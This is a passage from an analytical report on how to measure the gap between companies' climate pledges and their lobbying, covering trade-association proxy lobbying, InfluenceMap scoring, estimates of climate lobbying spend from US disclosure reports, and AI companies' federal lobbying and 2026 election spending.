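Brulle and Downie also interviewed 23 people, mostly senior staff at the associations, about how they choose between these activities. Some said that associations run negative campaigns because member companies don't want to be linked to such campaigns or, as one vice president of government affairs put it, "don't want to be the name on the door".

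### Letting the association take the blame

In 2020 the EU began debating stricter limits on exhaust pollution, known as Euro 7. Volkswagen took no public position of its own and lobbied through two car industry associations. Bosch, Germany's largest maker of car parts, submitted its own consultation responses and arranged meetings with policymakers. Volkswagen could easily have done the same, since it had more than twice as many lobbyists in Brussels as Bosch, and the industry was not divided over the rules.

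*Collective irresponsibility* (Toenshoff 2026) attributes the difference between Volkswagen and Bosch to reputation. Volkswagen sells to the public and had already been through an emissions scandal, so openly opposing cleaner air would have been embarrassing. Bosch is owned by a foundation and a family, and its car parts business sells to other companies. When the EU consulted on phasing out combustion engines in 2021, Volkswagen lobbied under its own name because its ambitious targets for electric cars gave it a popular position to advertise.

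Toenshoff tested the idea on about 450 large companies by comparing InfluenceMap's score for each company with the score for its associations. About 38% of the companies sold branded products to consumers who could switch to a competitor. The gap between the two scores was roughly 7 points wider for these companies than for the others, and about 5 points wider when Toenshoff compared companies in the same sector.

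Part of the gap came from companies staying silent. When associations took a strongly hostile position on a topic, averaging −1.5 on InfluenceMap's scale, consumer-facing companies stayed silent in an estimated 33.5% of cases and other companies in 26%. When associations were strongly supportive, at +1.5, consumer-facing companies stayed silent in only about 4% of cases, compared with 10.5% for other companies. Consumer-facing companies seem to voice popular positions themselves and leave unpopular ones to their associations.

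The Relationship Score is useful because it counts lobbying by a company's trade associations. If a company stays silent about a carbon tax while its association opposes the tax, only the Relationship Score falls.

The scores can't prove a motive, as Toenshoff acknowledges. They also track lobbying by topic rather than by individual law. If a company commented on a carbon tax in one country and its association opposed one in another, the data show both as having lobbied on the same topic, so Toenshoff probably undercounts how often companies stay silent.

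A survey experiment tested whether companies can avoid blame for lobbying by doing it through an association. Toenshoff recruited 3,638 people in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Italy, who all read about emissions from flying and the policies that governments were debating. Some also read one or more of three statements: that one airline had lobbied for climate policy, that another had lobbied against it, and that the airlines' association had lobbied against it. The different combinations made eight groups. Everyone then imagined booking a holiday and chose between the two airlines, sometimes with the greener one costing up to €30 more, and between each airline and a slower train.

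People who read that one airline had lobbied against climate policy were 28 percentage points more likely to choose its rival than people who read nothing about lobbying. Reading only that the airlines' trade association had done so had no significant effect on which airline people chose. These readers didn't switch to the train or become more willing to fly less, even if they were among those most worried about climate change. They did rate both airlines as less attractive, so they seem to have blamed the whole industry without acting on it.

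The 28 points would surely shrink in real life, where people book flights long after reading the news, if they read it at all. The lack of reaction to the association is more convincing, because respondents could have shown disapproval in a hypothetical choice without giving anything up. But they could not tell which airline had backed the association's position. A Relationship Score would give them some of that information, because it is assigned to each company and differs between competitors. Toenshoff did not test whether consumers would respond to it.

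### What membership implies

Companies object that joining an association doesn't mean agreeing with it. Google lists its memberships of sustainability groups but says that working with a group "doesn't mean that we endorse the organization's entire agenda". The mining company BHP disagrees with the US Chamber of Commerce about climate disclosure but values its work on trade and fiscal policy, according to Hiar and Cama (2024), in *Climate strife divides US Chamber. Will departures follow?*. A former chief sustainability officer of a large technology company told Meager (2024), in *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate*, that the Chamber was "very aligned" with the company on cyber security, data privacy and tax, and that for the staff who dealt with government those benefits outweighed the climate problem.

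The objection is serious. Hiar and Cama found at least 37 Chamber members that had gone on record disagreeing with it on climate, 10 of them with seats on its 84-member board. Pfizer, one of the 10, said it had tried to change the Chamber's position and failed. A company can also belong to associations that contradict each other. WRI's *Despite Shared Membership, US Chamber of Commerce and Business Roundtable at Odds* (2020) counted about 60 companies that belonged to both the Chamber and the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives that had taken a more favourable line on climate policy. The formula would give such a company a position in between, which might be one that neither the company nor either association held.

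Associations may not represent their average member. InfluenceMap's *Significant Jump in Large EU Companies Supporting Climate Policy Since 2019* (2025) found that the share of large European companies whose lobbying fully matched a 1.5°C pathway rose from 3% in 2019 to 23% in 2025, while the share of industry associations rose from 2% to 12%. InfluenceMap suspects a "lowest common denominator" effect, in which the few members most opposed to a rule set the association's position. Meager's source described the same effect at the Chamber, where climate policy is "existential" for fossil fuel companies and nice to have for the rest.

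Associations sometimes claim support they don't have. In February 2026, industry representatives in Antwerp gave European leaders a letter that asked for lower "carbon costs" and implied the backing of some 1,350 companies and associations. Weise (2026) reported in *Big EU lobby groups exaggerated industry attack on carbon price* that some of the companies later denied signing up to it.

Toenshoff's theory and the lowest common denominator account both predict that associations will be more hostile to climate policy than their members, but they have opposite implications for blame. If a few forceful members control the association, the other members are mainly at fault for not resisting, whereas if those other members are using the association as cover, it is doing what they want. An average can't show which of these is happening.

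Bruce Freed, who runs the Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Meager that the companies' excuse is a "cop-out". Associations can't survive without corporate fees, so members can tell them to stop. This argument applies better to a large member with a board seat than to a small one, since the Chamber claims to collect dues from about 300,000 companies. InfluenceMap's formula accounts for some of that difference by including the strength of the tie between a company and its association.

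Public dissent can also raise a company's score. If the company in the example publicly disagreed with association C and InfluenceMap cut the strength of that tie from 9 to 5, the Relationship Score would rise from 48.5% to 50.0%. The cut to 5 is only an illustration, because InfluenceMap gives no figure for how much dissent lowers a tie. For companies such as Shell and Ford, which had recorded disagreements with the Chamber and also held seats on its 14-person executive committee, the dissent lowers the strength of the tie and the seat raises it.

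Dissent does not always improve the score a company gets from its trade associations, because that score is a weighted average of theirs. A company that belongs to only one association gets that association's score, however weak the tie. If a company distances itself equally from all its associations, every weight shrinks in proportion and the average stays the same. Dissent could still reduce W, which depends partly on the strength of the ties, but only InfluenceMap knows by how much.

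The Relationship Score is easier to defend as a measure of what a company supports with its money and name than of what it believes. If it measures support, a company's dissent should count only as far as it weakens the association's lobbying. Dissent probably did weaken the lobbying against California's climate disclosure law. The Chamber's California branch opposed the bill, but Salesforce, Microsoft and Google publicly backed it, and a campaigner quoted by Meager credits large companies with saving it. By contrast, many of the disagreements that Hiar and Cama found were in obscure reports that companies had written because activist shareholders asked for them. Companies have also been able to state disagreements in CDP's questionnaire since 2013, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Tricks of the Trade*, but few legislators are likely to read those reports or the questionnaire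 responses.

InfluenceMap gives a company credit for disagreement with its trade association that it has communicated "clearly and transparently", and cites better corporate disclosure as an example. This seems too generous, because a statement in a shareholder report does the association no harm, while a letter to the legislators considering a bill undercuts its claim to speak for the whole industry. In March 2026, two weeks after Bloomberg's *Europe’s Biggest Business Lobby Calls for Carbon Market Overhaul* (2026) reported BusinessEurope's demand for reform, more than 100 companies and investors supported the carbon market in a letter to the European heads of government who would decide, *European Industry needs the predictability of a robust EU Emissions Trading System* (2026). InfluenceMap can also count a letter like that in the signatories' Organization Scores, so they can get credit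 even if their ties to the association stay the same.

Members' funding is harder to account for. Walmart told investors that it funds only certain Chamber programmes, such as its legal reform institute, which generally stay out of climate policy. Restricting funds in this way answers the complaint about dues better than a statement of disagreement does, though money for one programme may free up other money for climate lobbying. InfluenceMap does not list restricted funding among its factors for the strength of a tie. Anyone scoring technology associations' letters on AI bills would have to decide how to treat such funding, because some members will have joined for reasons unrelated to AI.

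TotalEnergies shows that a member's responsibility for an association's lobbying depends largely on what it does there. In 2019 it left American Fuel and Petrochemical Manufacturers, the American refiners' association, over differences on climate policy, which suggests that it takes its memberships seriously. In May 2026, according to internal emails that Marchand and Jordan saw, one of its executives discussed strategies for delaying and amending the Methane Regulation with members of a fossil fuel association. TotalEnergies did not answer their questions about its associations' lobbying on the regulation, but said it wanted to balance the rules with energy security. A company whose executive helps plan the lobbying can hardly say that it joined for other reasons. Outsiders seldom see such emails, though, and a board seat is often the best evidence they have of a member's role.

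## What climate pledges look like beside lobbying scores

Measuring the gap with these lobbying scores also requires data on companies' pledges and a rule for which combinations of pledge and lobbying count as a conflict. InfluenceMap's *Net Zero Greenwash* study of November 2023 combined pledges and lobbying scores and concluded that 58% of 293 large companies were at risk of "net zero greenwash" because of their lobbying.

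### Crossing the two datasets

InfluenceMap began with the 500 companies it tracked at the time and kept 293 that were on the Forbes 2000 list and had usable data on their targets and websites. Most of the pledges came from Net Zero Tracker, a public database of climate targets. A smaller group of stronger pledges came from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which verifies companies' targets.

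A target counted if Net Zero Tracker described it as net zero, carbon neutral, climate positive or something similar. An ordinary target to cut emissions by some percentage did not count. By these rules 232 companies had a net zero or similar pledge without SBTi verification, 22 had a verified one and 39 had neither. (InfluenceMap gives these as 79%, 8% and 13%, and the counts follow from its figures for web pages.)

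InfluenceMap then looked up the Performance Band of each company with a target. Bands from D to F (overall scores below 50) meant "significant risk", and bands from C to D+ (scores from 50 to 65) meant "moderate risk". GM, which pledged to be carbon neutral by 2040 and got a C− in InfluenceMap's *Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, a ranking of large US companies, would be at moderate risk.

This measure of the gap is coarse because it treats a 2050 target like a 2030 one and ignores whether the laws a company opposed had anything to do with its promise. The study's ten case studies are better evidence on that point. Repsol, a Spanish oil company with a 2050 net zero target, urged Spain's government to oppose the EU's 2035 emissions target for new cars. Nippon Steel, which has pledged carbon neutrality by 2050, opposed a carbon tax in Japan. But InfluenceMap picked the ten partly because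 they lobby heavily, so they are not typical of the 170 companies it classed as at risk.

### 58% of what?

InfluenceMap published only rounded percentages for each group of bands, but just one set of whole numbers fits them:

| Overall score | Bands | Companies with a target | Share of the 254 with a target | Share of all 293 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | A+ to B | 18 | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| 65 to 75 | B− to C+ | 60 | 23.6% | 20.5% |
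| 50 to 65 | C to D+ | 107 | 42.1% | 36.5% |
| Below 50 | D to F | 63 | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| No band | | 6 | 2.4% | 2.0% |

The 58% is therefore a share of all the companies, including the 39 that had no target. Euronews' *Lobbying undermines climate pledges of more than half the world's top companies* wrongly reported that nearly 60% "of those with" climate targets were at risk. The title of InfluenceMap's own press release, *58% of Top Companies' Climate Commitments Clash with Their Own Corporate Lobbying* (2023), invited the mistake because it reads as a share of commitments. Among companies with targets the figure is 67%, so the error understates the result. The 67% is also the better measure of a pledge-lobbying gap, because a company that has pledged nothing cannot have one.

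The share of companies at risk depends far more on the upper cut-off than on the denominator. With a cut-off of 50, 25% of companies with targets are at risk. The share rises to 67% at 65 and to 91% at 75, where InfluenceMap's "aligned" bands begin. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon (all B− in the US ranking) and Facebook (C+) score between 65 and 75, so a cut-off of 75 would count any of them with a target as at risk.

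The UN group's rule could support a line at either 50 or 75. It bans lobbying to "undermine" ambitious policy, which suggests 50, but it also demands that companies align their lobbying with the global goal, which suggests 75. The case for 65 is weaker than the case for either. The investor coalition Climate Action 100+ treats everything from B− to D+ as one group. InfluenceMap justifies splitting that group by calling companies from B− to C+ "increasingly supportive", but a score taken at one moment can't show a trend.

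If the scale works the way its published cut-offs imply, a score of 65 corresponds to an average of +0.6 on the five-point scale, where +1 means general support. The typical "moderate risk" company's record, with its associations counted in, therefore falls somewhere between unclear and mildly supportive. Such companies make up 107 of the 170. It is fair to say that two-thirds of companies with net zero pledges don't consistently support climate policy, but only about a quarter lobby against it.

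### A count by another assessor

Ceres assessed 96 of the S&P 100 companies in *Despite Ambitious Corporate Pledges, Major U.S. Companies Shy From Climate Policy Lobbying* (2021) and found that 92% had set targets to cut their own emissions. In the previous five years, about 40% had lobbied lawmakers for science-based climate policy and 21% had lobbied against it. These figures include the 13% that had done both, so about half had done neither.

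Of the 20 companies that had lobbied against climate policy, 17 had emissions targets. Those 17 made up 19% of all the companies with targets, which is close to InfluenceMap's 25%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. Ceres counts a company as an opponent if it lobbied against climate policy even once in five years, whereas InfluenceMap averages its record. A company that backed ten laws and fought one would therefore be an opponent under Ceres's method but might get a B from InfluenceMap. Ceres also accepted any emissions target and, in these figures, left out lobbying by associations. Still, both assessors found open opposition in a minority of companies with pledges. Neither assessor is disinterested. Ceres campaigns for climate policy and is one of the five investor networks that support Climate Action 100+ (Climate Action 100+, 2025).

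In Ceres's data, silence was much more common than opposition. InfluenceMap's bands are a poor measure of silent companies, because a company whose Engagement Intensity is too low for an Organization Score (below 5) can still get a band from its trade associations. Of the 136 companies in InfluenceMap's US ranking, 50 are in band D or lower, and 18 of those have an intensity below 5. Texas Instruments has a D and an intensity of 0. Lowe's, the home improvement chain, has a D and an intensity of 2, and the 2023 study named it among the misaligned companies with the most web pages about net zero.

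Counting these companies as at risk is consistent with the UN rule, which covers lobbying through associations. Lowe's belongs to associations that have opposed climate policy, but it has hardly lobbied against its own pledge itself. That is a different failing from direct lobbying and calls for a different remedy.

Few companies seem to be pushing their trade associations to change their climate positions, or leaving over them. In 2021, 73% of the companies Ceres studied belonged to the US Chamber of Commerce, which has an E− in InfluenceMap's ranking, and 7% had disclosed pushing it to change its position. Apple was the only one that had left for good over climate, in 2009. Ceres (2022) found that half of 104 companies had lobbied in the previous three years for at least one policy in line with the Paris Agreement, but only 3% had disclosed any action to change their associations' positions.

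### Companies that pledged nothing

InfluenceMap's 2023 study gave no bands for the 39 companies without a net zero target, so it doesn't show whether companies that pledge lobby better or worse than companies that don't.

If 80% of the 39 companies without a net zero pledge scored below 65, a pledge would be a mildly good sign, since only 67% of companies with one scored that low. If the share were 40%, a pledge would be a warning sign, and the case that companies use net zero targets as cover for hostile lobbying would be much stronger. The published 67% is consistent with either case. Even if the score bands for the 39 were available, the comparison would be rough, because some of those companies may have ordinary emissions targets.

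Of the 22 companies in the study with SBTi-verified targets, 14 scored 65 or more on lobbying, compared with 64 of the 232 with other net zero pledges. Companies with more demanding pledges therefore tended to lobby more supportively on climate policy. Some of this difference is probably due to sector, because an oil company has more to lose from climate laws and would also find it harder to set a verified net zero target.

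In the Ceres figures, three of the eight companies without a target (38%) had lobbied against climate policy, compared with 19% of those with targets. Eight companies are too few to support a firm conclusion. If targets made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

On this limited evidence, a climate pledge is a weak positive sign about a company's lobbying. It can still mislead if the public takes it as a promise to support climate laws, because most companies with pledges do not consistently support such laws.

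### Talking about net zero

InfluenceMap also tested whether companies that talk more about net zero have better lobbying scores. In August 2023 it used a Google search tool to count the pages on each company's website that contained terms such as "net zero" or "carbon neutral". It found 189,276 pages in total and compared each company's count with its overall lobbying score.

The correlation was 0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Squaring it shows that each quantity accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. The p-value was 0.06, so if there were no relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about six times in a hundred. Researchers usually want fewer than five, so the result could reflect a very weak relationship or none.

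InfluenceMap took this to suggest that many companies use the language of net zero without supporting climate policy. But the correlation shows only that the number of pages doesn't help predict how a company lobbies. It would be just as low if every company lobbied well, however much it wrote.

The count is also a poor measure of how much a company talks. It depends on the size of the website, and InfluenceMap warns that the search tool's results vary. The median company had 137 pages but the average was 646, because 22% of the companies had 83% of the pages. A few huge websites can strongly affect an ordinary correlation, so one based on the companies' ranks would have been safer.

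Of the 63 companies with more net zero pages than average, 42 were in band C or lower. That is two-thirds, the same share as for all companies with targets. Only 17% scored below 50, compared with 25% of that wider group. Three (Apple, Enel and Iberdrola) were in band B or higher. An observer can therefore infer almost nothing about a company's lobbying from its heavy use of net zero language.

### Europe since 2019

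The 2023 study covers a single point in time. The best source on change over time is InfluenceMap's *European Industry and the EU's Climate Policy 2024–29* (2025), which compares the lobbying of nearly 200 European companies in 2019 and 2025 but does not cover pledges.

The share of fully aligned companies rose from 3% to 23%, while the share lobbying against a 1.5°C pathway fell from 34% to 13%. (e-mc2.gr and ESG Post's *Corporate climate lobbying in the EU becomes more science-aligned* give 14%, but InfluenceMap's study and press release both give 13%.) The share at least partly aligned rose from 24% to 52%, though the InfluenceMap press release gives a starting figure of 27%. The shift is large either way, and it happened while the EU was passing its Green Deal climate laws. These figures don't show whether being scored contributed to it.

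InfluenceMap reports shares for each year, so its results don't show how many companies changed their position. The study excludes lobbying on financial regulation and on the EU's rules for corporate sustainability reporting. Companies also dispute some of the scores. Lufthansa was among the five worst performers once InfluenceMap took account of how much companies lobby. It told e-mc2.gr that it did not oppose the EU's mandate for sustainable aviation fuels or the inclusion of aviation in emissions trading, and wanted only "competition-neutral implementation".

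Associations still lag behind companies, with 12% fully aligned, but many have improved without reaching the top bands. InfluenceMap published bands for 25 of the most important associations. Of the 23 with a band in both 2019 and 2025, 19 improved, two stayed where they were and two fell. The German carmakers' association went from E− to D+, a rise of at least 20 points. BusinessEurope, the main cross-sector lobby in Brussels, rose only from E+ to D−. The two that fell were Confindustria, the Italian business federation, and Copa-Cogeca, which represents farmers. Only four of the 25 were in band B or higher in 2025, three of them from the clean energy industry.

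### The United States and the largest emitters

American companies lobby against climate policy far more often than European ones. InfluenceMap's *US Corporate Climate Advocacy Going Into 2025* (2024) rated 14% of 178 American companies and associations aligned with the science, 47% partly aligned and 39% misaligned. In Europe 19% were misaligned. Associations account for part of the American figure, since 24 of the 37 in the sample (65%) were highly negative. Without the associations, about 46 of the remaining 141 companies were misaligned, or 33%. That is roughly two and a half times the 13% InfluenceMap found among European companies a few months later.

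The middle category is harder to compare across studies, so the share of misaligned companies is the safer number to follow. In December 2024 InfluenceMap rated 63% of European companies and associations "partially aligned" and 18% fully aligned, for a total of 81%. In May 2025 only 52% of European companies were fully or partially aligned. The drop came from a change in categories, not from companies suddenly turning against climate policy. The first study divided everyone into three groups, while the second left 35% of companies neither aligned nor misaligned, so "partially aligned" must have become a narrower term.

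InfluenceMap does not appear to have repeated its 2023 comparison of pledges and lobbying, but Climate Action 100+ publishes data on both for 164 of the world's largest corporate emitters. In October 2025, 80% had a long-term target for cutting emissions, and 2% met InfluenceMap's overall test for lobbying in line with the Paris Agreement. That was down from 4% a year earlier, a difference of three or four companies. The companies' direct lobbying was no worse than in 2024, and the decline came from their trade associations. Progress had stalled after several years of improvement. Because InfluenceMap supplies the lobbying scores, these results are not an independent check on its method.

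Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) found net zero targets at 1,246 of 1,957 listed companies, or 64%. In the United States the share slipped from 52% to 51% in a year. Of the companies with targets, 78% had a plan to meet them, but only 11% met all seven of the tracker's minimum criteria for a credible target. Among the 50 largest companies, more had weakened or dropped emissions targets than had strengthened them, mostly since 2024. Banks and oil and gas companies were prominent among those that weakened or dropped theirs.

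This creates a problem for any measure built like InfluenceMap's, because a company can leave the register by dropping its target. If 20 of the 63 companies at significant risk had done so, the headline figure would have fallen from 58% to 51% without any change in lobbying. But a company that keeps its 2050 target and abandons its 2030 milestone would stay on the register. Tracking the gap over time would require a fixed list of companies and lobbying scores for all of them, including those that have given up their pledges.

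## Lobbying money as a second measure

InfluenceMap can score lobbying only when there is a public record of what the company said, so it misses most private meetings. But US law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government, including on private meetings. Finance researchers have used these reports to estimate how much companies spend for and against climate policy, and campaigners have used them to track lobbying on AI.

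### What a lobbying report contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a company's in-house lobbyists, and any outside firms it hires, to file regular reports, which have been quarterly since 2008. Each report names the client, the lobbyists, the issues they worked on and the chambers of Congress or agencies they contacted. It also gives a single dollar total, which is the client's fee for an outside firm, or the relevant share of salaries plus other lobbying costs for in-house lobbyists. As Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024, updated May 2026) explain in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, a report doesn't have to state which side the client took or how much of the money went to each issue.

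cainhillier's *Feeling the Elephant*, a blog post on AI lobbying, gives an example. In the last quarter of 2024 Microsoft paid $60,000 to West Front Strategies, a Washington lobbying firm. One section of the firm's report lists artificial intelligence alongside cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy and government surveillance. Two other sections cover antitrust policy and a pair of patent bills. A reader can't tell whether AI took up most of the firm's time or five minutes of it, which members of Congress the lobbyists met, or whether Microsoft wanted more regulation of AI or less.

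The reports also cover only federal lobbying, which accounts for about 70% of combined federal and state lobbying spending since 2015. They would omit a company's lobbying on a California bill such as SB 1047. Only 19 states publish lobbying data good enough for researchers to use.

### Finding the climate money

Leippold and colleagues started with all 1,429,372 federal lobbying reports from 2001 to 2025 and kept the 288,596 that belonged to companies listed in the United States. They counted an issue in a report as climate-related if its description contained one of 14 phrases, such as "greenhouse gas" or "fuel economy", or named a climate bill. They treated a bill as a climate bill if its title or subtitles contained one of the phrases, and 3,157 of the roughly 251,000 bills they checked did. Of the reports they kept, 28,290, or about 10%, had at least one climate issue.

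Because a report gives only one sum, they divided it equally among the issues:

Climate spending = total sum × (climate issues ÷ all issues)

If a company reports $100,000 and lists four issues, one of them on climate, the method assigns $25,000 to climate. Applied to AI, it would assign a third of Microsoft's $60,000, or $20,000, to the section that mentions AI, although that section also covers several other subjects. An equal split is a sensible guess when nothing else is known. The errors may partly cancel out over thousands of reports, but the estimate for any one company could be badly wrong.

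### Inferring the side from party donations

Leippold and colleagues then used each company's donations to political parties to infer which side of climate policy it was on, because party predicts climate votes in Congress very well. On a scorecard of environmental votes that runs from 0 to 1, Democrats average above 0.8 every year, while nearly all the Republican yearly averages are below 0.2.

The researchers classified a company's climate lobbying as anti-climate if its executives gave at least 75% of their donations over the previous three years to Republicans, and as pro-climate if they gave at least 75% to Democrats. When the executives gave nothing or split their money more evenly, the researchers looked at donations by the lobbyists named in the report. They classified the report only if more than half of those lobbyists had donated and all the donors leaned heavily to the same party.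 This method classified 16,749 of the 28,290 climate reports, 8,710 as anti-climate and 8,039 as pro-climate. The researchers excluded the other 41%.

The method could misclassify lobbying by General Motors. GM's executives have given 78% of their party donations since 2010 to Democrats, and the paper presents the company as an example of pro-climate positioning. Yet in 2025 GM lobbied the Senate to cancel the waiver that allows California's electric car rule. If the executives' recent donations also went mostly to Democrats, the method would count any climate lobbying money GM reported for that campaign as pro-climate.

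The researchers tested their method by having GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, read the descriptions of climate issues and judge which side each company was on. GPT-4 could not tell in 76% of the climate reports. It classed 20% as pro-climate and 4% as anti-climate, so companies seem more willing to disclose their side when they support a climate policy. When GPT-4 could tell, its answers tended to agree with the donation method. Companies with more anti-climate spending by that method were also more likely to have an InfluenceMap grade between D and F.

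Share prices provide similar evidence. In April 2010 Senator Lindsey Graham withdrew his support for climate legislation, which effectively doomed the Waxman-Markey bill. Shares in companies that had spent more against the bill then rose relative to others in their industries. The surprise announcement of the Inflation Reduction Act, a large package of climate subsidies, had the opposite effect in July 2022.

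These tests are good evidence that the method is right more often than not across hundreds of companies. They don't show that it is right about a particular company, which a measure of the pledge-lobbying gap needs to be. The paper estimates that errors make up about 3% of the variation in its anti-climate measure and 24% in its pro-climate one, but these estimates assume that errors are random from year to year. A company whose executives' donations are misleading would probably be misclassified every year, and the estimates would miss much of that error.

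### $267,000 against, $195,000 for

Companies that lobby on climate spend an average of $267,000 a year on anti-climate lobbying and $195,000 on pro-climate lobbying. These averages cover 3,087 cases, each one company's climate lobbying in one year, and include cases where the company spent nothing on one side or the other. Without those zeros, the average is roughly $470,000 a year for companies that lobbied against climate policy and $410,000 for companies that lobbied for it. Across all cases, the median is $25,000 against and zero for, so a few heavy spenders account for much of the total. Oil and gas companies spent about $262 million on anti-climate lobbying between 2001 and 2025, and utilities spent about $251 million. Utilities also spent more than any other sector on pro-climate lobbying.

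The figures move with the version and the definitions:

| Estimate | Against | For | Extra spent against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 version, data to early 2023 | $277,000 | $185,000 | 50% |
| May 2026 version, data to 2025 | $267,000 | $195,000 | 37% |
| May 2026, counting climate phrases but not bill names | $193,000 | $114,000 | 69% |
| May 2026, adding trade associations' lobbying | $288,000 | $200,000 | 44% |

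The change between the two versions partly reflects newer data. The last two rows use the same companies and years as the row above them, so they show the effect of definitions alone. For the last row, the researchers divided each trade association's spending among its members in proportion to revenue. This is cruder than InfluenceMap's method, which weights members by how close they are to the association.

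The researchers also tried assigning sides by InfluenceMap's grades, ignoring donations. On that basis, 80 companies spent $505 million against climate policy and 81 spent $286 million for it, a difference of 77%. This method covers fewer companies, so the figures are not directly comparable. Companies spent more against climate policy than for it in every variant, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the method.

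The row that ignores bill names is also relevant to Leippold and colleagues' finding, in the 2024 version, that heavy anti-climate lobbyists tended to "camouflage" their lobbying by citing only the titles and codes of bills and avoiding words about climate. HKU Business School's *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, a summary of that version, calls this intentional.

The newer averages don't fit that reading well. About 28% of the anti-climate money can be found only by searching for bill names, compared with 41% of the pro-climate money. Naming a bill is also a more precise disclosure than writing "climate change", because anyone can look the bill up. The finding does show that a simple keyword search misses a lot of lobbying, which matters for the counts of AI lobbyists.

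### Counting AI lobbyists

In *Generative Influence* (2026), a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady counted AI lobbyists by searching federal lobbying reports from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. The number of clients rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000 over the same period.

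One keyword match in a report is enough for its lobbyists to be counted. Microsoft's $60,000 report would probably have added all three of its lobbyists to the 2024 total, however little they talked about AI. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that the lobbyists work on many issues and that keyword searches also miss some lobbying. For example, a search would miss a company that writes "energy infrastructure" when it means data centres.

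The count also includes many organizations besides the companies that build the most capable models. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. The tax software company Intuit had 51, more than Google's 45, and Walmart had 28, the same as the chipmaker Nvidia. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list of the biggest clients, which stops at 28 lobbyists. Many of the companies on it use AI and may care mainly about copyright, procurement or liability. The 26% figure is therefore good evidence that AI has become a mainstream lobbying subject, but weak evidence of how hard AI developers are fighting safety rules.

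### What the AI companies report spending

Lobbying spending gives a better picture of individual developers. According to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times story, Anthropic's federal lobbying spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million, much as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any Big Tech company, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

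The newest lobbying figure for OpenAI and Anthropic also includes Nvidia. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that the three companies together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second and 61% more than a year earlier.

The largest totals are the hardest to interpret. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). But it also lobbies on content moderation, digital taxes, privacy and online safety, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Its total is therefore an upper limit on its AI lobbying, which could be far lower. Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying spending presumably concerns AI, since they do little else. Bloomberg Government's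 *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, across all clients.

These sums don't show what the money was for. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in each of the first two quarters of 2026, but it is pushing Congress to impose new rules on the industry, so its higher spending doesn't indicate stronger opposition to regulation. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on in the second quarter. Lobbying to strengthen a bill and lobbying to kill it could both be described as lobbying on "AI safety standards".

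The total doesn't measure opposition to regulation, though people often treat it as if it does. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But POGO also notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, and its $7.5 million total includes Anthropic's spending.

### Election money on both sides

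Lobbying reports leave out election spending, which for some AI companies is much larger than their lobbying spending. Most of the election money goes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they act independently of candidates. Some goes through "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to such groups ahead of the November 2026 midterms. The donors it names are OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, Anthropic, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

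The money went to opposing camps. On the side of more regulation, Anthropic gave $40 million of its own money to Public First Action in two donations (Earle 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). That was about 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

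The largest network on the other side is Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed its election filings for The Intercept, a news site. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network's money came largely from an OpenAI executive and from investors in the company. If the Campaign Legal Center's total includes Anthropic's $40 million, about $140 million came from other donors, and most of that was probably on Leading the Future's side. The total combines company and personal money, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI itself gave.

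The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. According to Earle, groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting him. If the two counts cover the same spending, roughly $11 million went towards defeating him. He lost in June. The $21.3 million total indicates how much the industry cared about the race, but not which outcome it wanted.

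After the primaries, the spending became harder to follow. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races, and only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to closely contested races. Sledge's analysis also found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

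The advertisements do little to identify a position on AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leippold and colleagues' method would not work here because AI money backs both parties and the biggest fight took place inside a Democratic primary. Researchers can infer a company's likely view of a carbon tax from its donations to a party, but very little about its view of AI safety testing.

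### Whose money counts

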